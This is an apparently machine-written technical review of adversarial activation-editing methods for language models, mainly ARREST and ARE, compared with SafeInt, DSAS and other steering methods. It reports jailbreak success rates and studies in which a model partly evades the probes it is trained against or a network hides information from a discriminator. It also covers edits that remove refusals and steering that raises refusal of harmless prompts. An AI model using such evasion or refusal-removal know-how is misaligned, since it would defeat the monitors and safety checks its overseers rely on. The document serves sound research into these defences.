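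The reconstruction loss penalises any change to the activations of harmless and plainly harmful requests, which the model already handles well. It doesn't apply to jailbreaks, so it doesn't discourage changes to their activations, whereas a penalty on distance from the original activation would do so in ARREST.

On Vicuna-7B, SafeInt cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 90% to 0% and of AutoDAN attacks from 82% to 2%, as judged by a language model on 50 requests per attack. SafeInt was trained only on GCG attacks. When attackers reran both searches against the defended model, neither succeeded on these requests. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality out of 10, fell from 5.21 to 5.09.

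The ablation shows how much each loss contributes on Vicuna.

| Losses | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 82 | 54 | 5.21 |
| All three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5.09 |
| Without contrastive | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.26 |
| Without reconstruction | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4.09 |

PAIR is an attack in which a language model rewrites the request. With 50 requests, 2% is a single reply, so removing the contrastive loss made a difference of one to three replies. The frozen classifier therefore accounted for most of the defense's effect, while the reconstruction loss preserved the quality of replies. AutoDAN still succeeded 55.7% of the time against ARE on a Vicuna model of the same size, even though ARE retrains its discriminator. The two tests used different requests and perhaps different attack settings, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but they don't suggest that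 a frozen classifier is weaker than a retrained one.

### Deciding when to edit

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, left the map alone and worked on when to apply it. Their method, DSAS, multiplies any edit T by a gate g between 0 and 1, computed separately for each token:

$$(1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h), \qquad g(h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

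A logistic regression at each layer learns θ and b by separating source examples, such as toxic sentences, from control examples that the edit should not change. This gate has the same form as a one-layer discriminator, but it stays in the model after training and controls the strength of the edit.

Suppose each activation is a single number, T is a shift of 4, and g(x) = sigmoid(2(x + 4)). A source activation at −2 moves by 3.93, and a harmless one at −6 moves by 0.07. A borderline activation at −3.5 still moves by 2.92, so the gate has a similar problem with borderline requests to Chen and colleagues' steering field.

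For each edit, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity within 5% and MMLU within 3% of the unedited model's. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Mean shift | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| Mean shift with gate | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
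| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with gate | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |

A gated constant shift beat ungated LinEAS on all three models. Under these limits on lost ability, applying the edit selectively helped more than using a better map.

The researchers also trained the gate and the LinEAS map together. With only a loss for moving toxic activations, the gate opened almost fully for every input, because nothing penalized opening it. They fixed this by adding a penalty on any change to the control activations, much like SafeInt's reconstruction loss. ARREST has no such penalty and trains only on activations that need correcting, so nothing in its training teaches the generator to leave other inputs' activations unchanged.

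### How they compare with ARREST

| Method | Needs pairs | Map | Fitted values | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARREST | Yes | Nonlinear network | About 33 million | Two networks in competition |
| Linear-AcT | No | One line per coordinate | 0.2 million | Formula |
| LinEAS | No | One line per coordinate | 0.2 million | Gradient descent, fixed loss |
| SafeInt | No | Linear, in a few directions | 8,193 per direction | Gradient descent, frozen classifiers |
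| DSAS | No | Any map, with a gate | Half as many as LinEAS, plus the map | Logistic regression |
| SAKE | No | Full linear | 16.8 million per fact | Formula |

The figures for Linear-AcT and LinEAS are for Qwen-7B, and those for SafeInt and SAKE assume activations of 4,096 numbers.

ARREST needs pairs partly because its generator is so flexible. A line with a positive slope keeps values in their original order, so it can't scramble a prompt's content as an unrestricted network could. The extra flexibility would be justified if straight lines couldn't map activations onto the reference distribution. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activation coordinates have distributions with a single peak, which suits a straight line, and noted that distributions with several peaks would need a curved map.

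Even a nonlinear map can be trained without a discriminator. Dasgupta and colleagues considered diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, but argued, without testing it, that these lack the adversarial dynamics needed to model sharp boundaries. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a nonlinear activation editor with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It mixes a noise vector a₀ with a real activation a₁ to get (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁, and a network learns by regression to predict the direction a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, t and a text description. This target is known for every training example, so the method doesn't need a discriminator to judge the output.

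A fixed loss can also compare whole activations, including correlations between their dimensions. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which converts each activation into a long list of features and compares the averages of those features between edited and reference activations. This discrepancy equals the largest gap in average score that a critic could achieve if its score were a weighted sum of those features, with a limit on the overall size of the weights. A formula gives the best such critic, so it needs no training. However, the features are fixed in advance, whereas a discriminator can learn which differences matter.

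Fixed losses are also easier to train with. When a fixed loss falls, the edited activations are closer to the reference by that measure, whereas a generator's adversarial loss can fall just because the discriminator got worse. Adversarial training can also be sensitive to the balance between the two networks. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains one language model adversarially to imitate another's text, and its generator hardly improved without a warm-up for the discriminator. Even with a fixed loss, running LinEAS for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 gradually damaged the model.

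This evidence doesn't show whether a discriminator produces better edits. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a discriminator and a closed-form or distributional alternative for training an activation editor on the same model and data. ARREST's baselines include ITI but no transport map, and the papers on Activation Transport, LinEAS, SafeInt, DSAS and SAKE include no adversarially trained editor. The closest comparison is Jiang and colleagues' ablation of GANPO, in which a transformer discriminator beat a fixed squared-error penalty by 2.66 points. But that penalty compared individual activations rather than distributions, and it was meant to keep activations in place during preference tuning, not to move them.

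Dasgupta and colleagues did not test ARREST with the maximum mean discrepancy in place of the discriminator and everything else unchanged. This experiment would be quick, because the generator trains in minutes on saved activations from a single layer. They could also try adding the difference between the average reference and source activations, which takes no training.

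## What it shows when the discriminator is fooled

ARE and ARREST are both meant to leave the discriminator unable to distinguish edited activations from reference activations better than chance. That result would show that the model is in an aligned state only if three premises hold. The discriminator has to be strong enough to find any difference that matters. The reference activations have to represent aligned behaviour rather than just a writing style or a prompt format. And the layers after the edit have to respond to an edited activation as they would to a genuine one. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dasgupta and colleagues report a direct test of any of these premises, so the only evidence apart from the models' replies is plots.

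### A discriminator at chance

If a classifier has to sort equal numbers of edited and reference activations, its expected accuracy can't exceed

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of activations. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An accuracy of 75% on new data therefore shows that TV is at least 0.5. An accuracy of 50% shows only that TV is at least zero, which is always true. A discriminator that succeeds proves that there is a difference, but one that fails proves nothing unless it is close to the best possible. ARREST's one-layer discriminator may be far from that, because it can detect only differences in averages.

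Even a discriminator with a suitable architecture can fail because the generator keeps changing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to convert tweets into vectors, from which a classifier predicted either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the tweeter's race (inferred largely from dialect), gender or age from the same vectors, and trained the network to lower the adversary's accuracy toward the 50% that guessing would score.

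In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy for each combination, with and without adversarial training.

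| Main task | Trait | No adversary | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary ended near 50% accuracy in all four cases, so its accuracy did not indicate how much adversarial training had removed. Training removed 8.5 of the 14.5 points above chance in the first row but only 1.6 of 10.1 in the third.

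Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once. These helped to some extent, but none removed all the information. Restarting the adversary from new random weights every few passes brought no further improvement. ARE relies on continued training to stop its discriminator depending on fragile features, but Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also trained throughout and still missed a good deal of the information.

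The same check would work for an activation editor. A researcher would freeze the editor, train new classifiers, some larger than the original discriminator, to tell edited activations from reference ones, and measure their accuracy on new prompts. The researcher could also train several discriminators on separate data and keep some of them out of the editor's training.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran both kinds of check on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments and added a penalty equal to the probability of toxicity given by frozen linear probes. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic reply above a random non-toxic one. For the probes used in training, AUC was 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.942 to 0.958 with the penalty. For newly trained probes, it was 0.958 without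 the penalty and 0.957 to 0.973 with it. The model seems to have partly evaded the probes it was trained against, while new probes could detect toxicity as well as before.

The effect and the change in behaviour were both small. In a single run on 100 test prompts, toxic replies fell from 38% to 35%. A high AUC isn't a failure in itself, because these probes separate toxic replies from non-toxic ones rather than edited activations from a reference. If a model still writes some toxic replies, its activations should differ between those and its non-toxic replies.

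When Wehner and Fritz used probes only to choose preferred and rejected replies for DPO, toxicity fell from 23% to about 15%, and the training probes still had an AUC of at least 0.977. They suspect that models evade probes more easily when gradients pass through the probe, as they do through the discriminator in ARE and ARREST.

### What the reference stands for

If no classifier, however strong, could separate the edited activations from the reference, the edited model would also have the reference's faults. Llama2-7B answered 34.27% of TruthfulQA questions correctly when prompted to be truthful, so a perfect copy of that state would presumably get about two-thirds of them wrong. A perfect match also wouldn't guarantee the right state for each prompt, because many maps produce the same distribution.

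A discriminator also relies on whatever most easily separates its two sets, which may have little to do with truth or safety. In ARE's truthfulness data, every target prompt begins with a request that the anti-target prompts lack. Repeating the training with a different request, such as "Please give a detailed answer", would show how much this matters. If the TruthfulQA score rose by as much, the target's truthfulness could not explain the gain.

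For ARREST on harmful requests, the two sets of activations come from models with different weights. A researcher could run harmless requests through both models and apply the discriminator trained on harmful ones. If it still separated the two models' activations, it would have mostly learned to detect which model produced an activation, rather than whether that model was about to refuse.

### How later layers respond

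The discriminator and the rest of the language model compute different things from the same vector. If an edited activation differs from a reference activation by δ, the logit of a one-layer discriminator with weight vector w changes by w · δ, which is zero whenever δ is perpendicular to w. A 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w, and later layers may respond strongly to any of them. Retraining the discriminator changes w, but only while the average edited activation still differs from the average reference activation.

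On harmful requests, ARREST also depends on the base model's later layers responding to a safety-tuned activation as the sibling's would. A researcher could test this without a generator by recording the real reference activation ĥ in the safety-tuned sibling for each harmful request, inserting it into the base model at the site that ARREST edits, and generating a reply. If the base model still complied, matching the reference at that site would not be enough, and something else would have to explain any success ARREST had. If it refused, the researcher could insert G(h) instead and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those from ĥ.

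The replies in ARREST's experiments show that later layers respond to its edits. But this is evidence about behaviour, and it would be just as strong if the edits had never fooled the discriminator.

### Hidden details in CycleGAN

CycleGAN, an image-translation method, shows how much one network can read from a difference that people can barely see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, without telling it which photograph went with which map. One generator, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Each kind of image had its own discriminator. A cycle loss,

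$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

also required each photograph x and each map y to survive a round trip. Its purpose was to make F preserve the content of the photograph instead of producing a convincing map of somewhere else.

The maps looked realistic, but the photographs that G rebuilt from them were suspiciously accurate. One original photograph had black dots on a white roof. The map showed the area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the generated map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

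They then added random noise to the maps. Noise too faint to notice, with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that G's reconstruction relied mostly on the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

The cycle loss rewarded this hiding. Many photographs, with different roof colours or trees, correspond to the same map, so a plain map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the original. F could reduce the cycle loss only by encoding the missing details in the map it generated, and training against the discriminator favoured a faint encoding. The discriminator was trained on real and generated maps throughout, but the pattern remained.

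Neither ARE nor ARREST has a cycle loss, which would train a second network to recover the original activation, so neither directly rewards hiding details of the original in the edited activation. The nearest equivalent is ARREST's reconstruction loss, if it penalises distance from the original activation, as the ablation suggests. It would then favour edits that change only what the discriminator detects, perhaps leaving traces of the false answer. This effect is probably weak at the small values of λ that worked best. It would be stronger in an editor that added a cycle loss to avoid mixing up prompts, which is a natural idea when the training data has no pairs.

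Chu and colleagues extend their warning to GANs in general, because a loss computed by passing one network's output through another can reward outputs that exploit the second network's weaknesses. In ARE and ARREST, the second network is the discriminator.

### Merging clusters in ARE

To illustrate ARE's training, Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's vectors for 128 normal and 128 malicious prompts. They used t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. The two kinds of prompt start as separate clusters. After one epoch (a round of training), the malicious prompts' vectors have begun to move towards the normal ones, and after 30 the clusters have nearly merged. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining differences negligible, "indicating a successful editing process".

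The edit in this example appears to make the model less safe. Zhang and colleagues expected the original model to refuse every malicious prompt, and they wanted malicious and harmless prompts to get similar responses. A model that processes a request for malware much like a request for a recipe will probably answer both. Training in the opposite direction could merge the two groups of activations just as neatly, by moving those for harmless prompts in among those for refused ones. The merger shows that the model processes the two kinds of prompt alike, but not whether it answers both or refuses both.

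The plot is also weak evidence that the clusters merged. It reduces 20,480 numbers per prompt to two, and t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so the size of a gap in the plot means little. A better test would be to train a new classifier on the full vectors and score it on new prompts.

### The narrow cluster in ARREST

Dasgupta and colleagues made their plot with principal component analysis (PCA), which is easier to interpret because it is a linear projection. The centre of a projected cluster is the projection of the cluster's true centre, so two centres that are apart in the plot are also apart in the full space, although centres that coincide in the plot may still differ in other directions.

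The edited cluster's centre lies between the base and reference centres, so its average still differs from the reference average, and even a one-layer discriminator can detect that difference. In the toy case with references following N(2, 1), if the edited activations were centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single threshold would sort the two groups with about 92% accuracy. Accuracy on the real activations depends on how much the clusters overlap. But the plot gives no reason to think that a newly trained discriminator would be fooled, and if it wouldn't be, the argument from a fooled discriminator doesn't apply to ARREST.

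The edited cluster is also narrower than the other two, which Dasgupta and colleagues take as a sign of stability. They attribute a broad distribution to "excessive exploration" and suppressed internal signals of safety and factuality. Their reading is plausible for harmful requests, most of which call for much the same refusal. But a broad distribution doesn't seem to make a model unreliable, since the safety-tuned siblings have the broader distribution and had lower attack success than ARREST in most tests.

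The rival explanation is partial collapse, often called mode collapse, which ARREST's one-layer discriminator does little to prevent. Collapse would be a more serious problem for factual questions than for refusals, because different factual questions need different answers.

Ordinary averaging could also narrow the cluster, if the reconstruction loss pulls G(h) towards the average partner. For each coordinate,

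$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{h}) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{h} \mid h]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\hat{h} \mid h)\right]$$

The generator can reproduce only the first term on the right. If h predicts a quarter of the variance in ĥ, the edited activations will have half the standard deviation of the reference, simply because the generator can't predict the rest of the variance.

A two-dimensional plot can't distinguish between these explanations. If activations had a variance of 100 in each of two directions and 1 in each of the other 4,094, a plot of those two directions would show less than 5% of the total variance. A generator could reduce the variance in those two directions and preserve all of it in the others, or do the reverse. Varied replies don't distinguish between the explanations either, because information about the prompt also reaches later layers through the residual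 stream.

A more direct test would replace G(h) with its average over all prompts and generate the replies again. If the truthfulness and refusal scores stayed the same, a constant vector would work as well as the generator on these measures. If the scores fell, the edited activations would still contain useful differences between prompts, even if their cluster looks narrow.

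## Whether the edited models keep their general ability

Zhang and colleagues claim that ARE leaves a model's other abilities intact, and Dasgupta and colleagues claim the same of ARREST. Neither group tested knowledge or reasoning unrelated to the edit, or counted refusals of harmless requests. Jiang and colleagues ran general tests on GANPO and found scores within 0.4 points of plain DPO, but GANPO holds activations in place rather than moving them. Most of the useful evidence comes from steering methods that have no discriminator, so it is only indirect evidence about ARE and ARREST.

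### Text quality after an ARE edit

Zhang and colleagues say ARE edits a model "without compromising baseline performance". Their main evidence is a test of Llama-2-7B-Chat's text quality after they trained it to stop refusing. They suspected that editing towards a fixed target makes a model repeat itself, and expected ARE to do better because retraining the discriminator keeps changing the target.

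One of their measures is the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of different four-word sequences}}{\text{number of four-word sequences}}$$

In a reply with 200 such sequences, a score of 7.5% means that 15 are repeats. A second measure gives the percentage of whole sentences that are repeats. The third, Self-BLEU, measures the overlap between different parts of a text on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better on all three. The table compares ARE with two fine-tuning methods that also remove refusals (Shadow Alignment and HEDA) and with the contrast vector from representation engineering.

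| Text from | Self-BLEU | Repeated four-word sequences (%) | Repeated sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast vector | 0.503 | 22.92 | 6.88 |
| Shadow Alignment | 0.215 | 23.60 | 0.06 |
| HEDA | 0.117 | 15.78 | 0.10 |
| ARE | 0.078 | 7.53 | 0.07 |
| Unedited model | 0.035 | 4.01 | 0.04 |
| Human writers | 0.008 | 1.10 | 0.00 |

ARE did clearly better than the other edits on the first two measures. But it more than doubled Self-BLEU and nearly doubled the repetition of four-word sequences compared with the unedited model. These increases are hard to reconcile with the claim that baseline performance didn't suffer.

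Some of this increase may come from the edited model answering more requests rather than from a loss of general ability. Of the three sample prompts that Zhang and colleagues print, one is a request for help with cheating in an exam and another is a request for help with insider trading. The unedited model would probably refuse both, and a short refusal has less room for repetition than a full answer. The third prompt is a harmless question about role-playing games, which the edited model answers sensibly. Comparing the two models on harmless prompts alone would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of answering more requests.

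The text-quality figures also cover only the edit that removes refusals. Zhang and colleagues give none for the edits towards refusal or truthfulness, which a developer would be more likely to want. The truthfulness edit raised the TruthfulQA score from 30.35% to 52.14%, so the edited model could still read a question and choose between five options. But choosing an option takes only a few words, so the result is little evidence of how well the model handles multi-step reasoning or long answers.

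### Gaps in ARREST's tests

Dasgupta and colleagues write that ARREST preserves "the intrinsic capability of the base model", although they note in reviewing earlier work that making a model safer often makes it less useful. They tested ARREST only on factual questions and harmful requests. They report no MMLU score, no perplexity and no replies to harmless instructions. Every reply also stopped at 64 tokens, so the tests couldn't have caught replies that start well and deteriorate after a few sentences.

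Dasgupta and colleagues say the method keeps correct answers to factual questions and improves wrong ones, but their scores are totals, which can't show this. LLaMA-2-7B answered 113 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly before the edit and 384 after it. It may have kept all 113 and gained 271, or lost all 113 and gained 384. They could find out by counting the answers that went from right to wrong, which needs no new experiment.

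ARREST's transfer experiment is the closest thing to a test of side effects. Two of the three generators trained on other questions lowered the score on CoQA, an ordinary reading-comprehension task, so an ARREST edit can make a model worse at a task outside the generator's training data, at least as measured by BLEURT.

An ablation on the number of layers gives a second sign of damage. Dasgupta and colleagues report that in early experiments, correcting several layers at once made replies less helpful and less fluent, which they attribute to disruption of the model's internal structure. They give no figures for helpfulness or fluency. Their plots show only attack success and truthfulness, neither of which improved meaningfully with more layers. They must have checked for the loss somehow, even if only by reading replies, but they don't report the same check for the single-layer edit they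 recommend.

ARREST uses one generator to make a model safer and another to make it more accurate. The best layer to edit can differ between benchmarks, so using both generators would often mean editing two layers. Dasgupta and colleagues call the framework unified but report no test with both generators running.

### Why an edit can change harmless answers

ARREST's safety generator appears to edit the activations of every request, but its losses cover only harmful ones.

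As a toy example, suppose each activation is a single number. Activations from harmful requests follow N(−2, 1), reference activations follow N(2, 1), and activations from harmless requests lie around −6. The table shows what three possible generators do to a typical activation of each kind.

| Generator | Harmful request at −2 | Harmless request at −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 4 to everything | 2 | −2 |
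| Output 2 for everything | 2 | 2 |
| Add 4 above −4, change nothing below | 2 | −6 |

Only the third generator leaves the harmless request unchanged. The first moves it to where harmful requests used to be, and the second turns it into a refusal. About 98% of the harmful activations lie above −4, so the first and third generators behave almost identically on the training data, and the small difference favours the first. All three have an average output at or near 2, and a one-layer discriminator can check only the average. A real network's output at −6 depends on its architecture and starting weights, and without a skip connection the network may change such an activation a great deal.

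ARREST replaces the contribution of only one attention block, which limits the damage because most of what the model has computed about a harmless request bypasses the generator. The generator may also change the activations of many harmless requests only slightly. The requests most at risk are those that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because their activations probably lie closest to the training data.

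The factual generator could also do harm if it has partly learned to make the model answer briefly. A user who asks for an essay may then get one accurate sentence, which would be less useful to them but would not lower a truthfulness score.

For ARREST, and for ARE, whose loss pushes harmless prompts towards the target too, the obvious remedy is a penalty on changes to harmless activations. In ARREST it could take the form

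$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert G(h_b) - h_b \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where h_b is the activation of a harmless request and μ is a weight. Removing a similar penalty from SafeInt cost Vicuna a full point out of 10 in conversation quality.

### Steering every token or only some

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects that the ARE and ARREST experiments leave out. It used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, both much larger than the models used for ARREST. A malicious system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering had to restore its honesty or compassion. The paper then tested the steered models on MMLU, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval compared each steered model's replies with those of the same model without steering, so a win rate below 50% means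 that steering made the replies worse.

They compared one uniform method with two selective ones. All three use a direction v̂ of length 1 that a logistic regression learned from 50 training scenarios. Uniform steering adds the same multiple of v̂ to every token's activation. The selective methods first compute ρ = h · v̂, the activation's position along the direction, and leave h unchanged if ρ is above the regression's decision boundary m. Below the boundary, one method moves the activation to a fixed target s and the other reflects it across the boundary:

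$$h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

The target s is α standard deviations above the average for aligned replies, and α sets the strength of the reflection. In the Llama results below, a language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100 under the malicious prompts. The MMLU figures are percentages.

| Steering | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
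|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Fixed target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Reflection | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Uniform steering at one of 80 layers lowered the MMLU score by about 13 points in one case and 7 in the other. At higher strengths in the dismissiveness test, the score fell below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options.

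Reflection preserved the most ability but restored the least honesty and compassion. The model scored 93 on honesty with an honest system prompt and 24 with the malicious one. Reflection recovered 38 of those 69 lost points, and uniform steering recovered 51. Reflection may therefore have preserved more ability partly because it changed the model's behavior less. Comparing the methods at equal honesty would be fairer. The case for reflection is stronger on compassion, where it scored 7 points lower than uniform steering but avoided nearly all of the MMLU loss.

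The fixed-target method lost 16 points under honesty steering even though it was selective. Herbster and colleagues traced this to the position of the boundary. On Llama, the activations of many neutral tokens fall below or around it, so the method edits text that has nothing to do with honesty. The effect also depends on how far those tokens move. Suppose the boundary is at 0, aligned replies average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a neutral token sits at −0.1. At the strength used for honesty, α = 36, the target is 8.2 and the token moves by 8.3. Reflection at its chosen strength of 4 moves it by 0.8. On Qwen, the fixed-target method changed MMLU by only about 0.6 points under honesty steering. The safety of a selective edit therefore depends on its boundary, which has to be checked on each model.

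A further test, on toxicity, indicates that steered text can be fluent and still much less useful. With uniform steering at a strength of 3, Llama's replies scored 85.0 for non-toxicity and 90.5 for coherence, close to the unsteered model's coherence score of 93.5 under a harmless prompt. At the same strength, the win rate against the unsteered model on ordinary instructions was 6%. The two results come from nearby layers, 26 and 29, so the edits weren't identical. Win rates for the selective methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength. Fluency measures such as ARE's repetition figures therefore can't replace a test of ability.

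Some damage appears only in longer text. In ten-turn conversations, uniform compassion steering raised the repetition of four-word sequences within a reply from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9. In a separate single-prompt test, strong uniform steering lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. ARREST's 64-token limit would have hidden both effects.

ARREST differs somewhat from both kinds of steering. Its generator can edit each activation differently, unlike a uniform shift, but it has no boundary above which it must leave an activation unchanged. It also edits less of the model than the method of Herbster and colleagues, which changes the whole residual stream at their chosen layer. ARREST could lower a model's MMLU score by almost nothing or by well over 10 points, and Dasgupta and colleagues published nothing that narrows the range.

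Knowledge tests alone wouldn't be enough to show that an edited model keeps its general ability. Activation Transport lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points in the toxicity tests. Chen and colleagues' steering field had similarly small effects on most ordinary tests, but it made Mistral refuse twelve times as many harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

### Measuring collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, tried to predict lost ability from the activations themselves. They treat each feature that a model represents as a direction f in activation space. If steering changes an activation from h to x, its effect on that feature is f · (x − h). Collateral damage is the average of the square of this effect over all the features that the user did not mean to change:

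$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f \cdot (x - h)\right)^2\right] = (x - h)^\top\, \Sigma\, (x - h)$$

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate the matrix Σ from activations on reference text. In effect, they assume that a shift does more harm in directions where activations are usually large. If activations have two numbers and Σ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a shift of length 1 gets a penalty of 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second.

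The researchers steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with two methods at several strengths and compared collateral damage with accuracy on six benchmarks. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is encouraging but less decisive than it looks, because a stronger edit both raises collateral damage and lowers accuracy, so the length of the edit alone might correlate with accuracy almost as well.

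The steering method COAST fixes how closely the activation must point in the desired direction, keeps its length unchanged, and searches for the version with the least collateral damage. The tests steered four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters away from refusing, so success here means a loss of safety. Adding a steering vector, as Turner and colleagues do, worked on 30 to 40% of prompts for Gemma-2-9B but lowered performance by 10 to 20%. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than that method at the same success rate.

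It had almost no advantage over a simpler method, Slerp, which rotates the activation towards the desired direction and also keeps its length.

| Model | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 | 60.43 | 52.68 | 54.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 | 65.70 | 51.67 | 52.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 | 72.17 | 19.28 | 19.48 |
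| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 | 71.39 | 7.64 | 6.93 |

Each accuracy is an average over six benchmarks of 100 questions each and a range of strengths, and none of the differences exceeds 0.33 points. COAST's advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come mostly from keeping the activation's length, with little from the weighting by Σ.

ARREST's losses don't keep the length of G(h) close to that of h on harmless requests. If the generator's output is much longer, the edited block will dominate the residual stream, and if it is much shorter, the block will contribute almost nothing. Dasgupta and colleagues could measure the length and the collateral damage of their edits from saved activations, without generating any text. A large value on harmless requests would be an early warning, though neither measurement would replace a benchmark.

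### How benefit and cost grow with the edit

Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage so that doubling the length of an edit, while keeping its direction, quadruples the damage. Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern for steering vectors in a 2024 theoretical analysis that Dasgupta and colleagues cite. Alignment rises in proportion to the size of the vector, while helpfulness falls with the square of its size. Small edits can therefore improve alignment with little loss of helpfulness, but the loss grows faster than the gain as edits get larger.

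A simplified version of the argument shows where the square comes from. Suppose that steering with a vector of size r raises the log-odds of the behaviour the user wants by 2r. On an unrelated question, the same vector has no reason to favour the right answer or the wrong ones. Suppose, then, that it changes the log-odds of each wrong answer against the right one by a random amount, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation r. The average effect on the odds is to multiply them by

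$$e^{r^2/2} \approx 1 + \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The changes that help and those that hurt cancel to first order, and what remains grows with r². If the wanted behaviour starts at a probability of 20% and the right answer at 80%, the averages give these results:

| Size of the edit | Wanted behaviour | Right answer to an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 78% |
| 1 | 65% | 71% |
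| 2 | 93% | 35% |

The first half-unit increase raises the wanted behaviour by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points. Going from 1 to 2 units raises the wanted behaviour by another 28 points but lowers accuracy by 36.

The argument holds only if the edit is a fixed vector whose effect on the wanted behaviour is proportional to its size, and its effect on unrelated questions is random. ARREST does not meet the first condition, because its generator produces a different edit for each activation and has no single size to adjust. The pattern might still hold roughly if ARREST's edits mostly share one direction, as the theory of the one-layer discriminator suggests they could.

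The second does not hold for over-refusal, because a push towards refusal also raises the chance of refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, rather than acting as random noise. If such a request starts with a 5% chance of refusal and receives the same push of 2r in log-odds, where r is the size of the edit, the chance rises to 13% at r = 0.5, 28% at r = 1 and 74% at r = 2. In log-odds, this harm grows exactly as fast as the benefit, so there is no range of small edits in which it nearly vanishes. An edit can avoid it only by treating the two kinds of request differently. A flexible generator could do this, unlike a steering vector, but it would have to learn the difference from harmless examples, and ARREST's training includes none.

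### A test for an adversarial editor

The missing experiment is to run the same model with and without the editor on tasks unrelated to the edit. For ARREST, the comparison should also include the safety-tuned version of the model and a constant shift by the difference in averages. The constant shift is the simplest alternative, so including it would show whether the trained generator does less damage to general ability. The researchers would need to tune the shift until it stops as many harmful replies as ARREST does. Otherwise, the weaker edit would seem less damaging only because it changes the model less.

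Knowledge is the easiest ability to test. A base model needs worked examples in its prompt, or its score will mostly reflect whether it answers in the right format, as probably happened with the TriviaQA scores measured before editing. The test also needs enough questions to detect a small loss. If the edit switches 5% of answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 2.2 points with 100 questions and 0.22 with 10,000, so only the larger test could detect a loss of 1 point.

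Arithmetic problems that take several written steps would test both reasoning and how the generator handles tokens deep into a reply, which its training data doesn't cover. To test long answers, people or a well-checked language model could compare edited and unedited replies of several hundred tokens to the same instructions, as AlpacaEval does. It would also help to record repetition and length.

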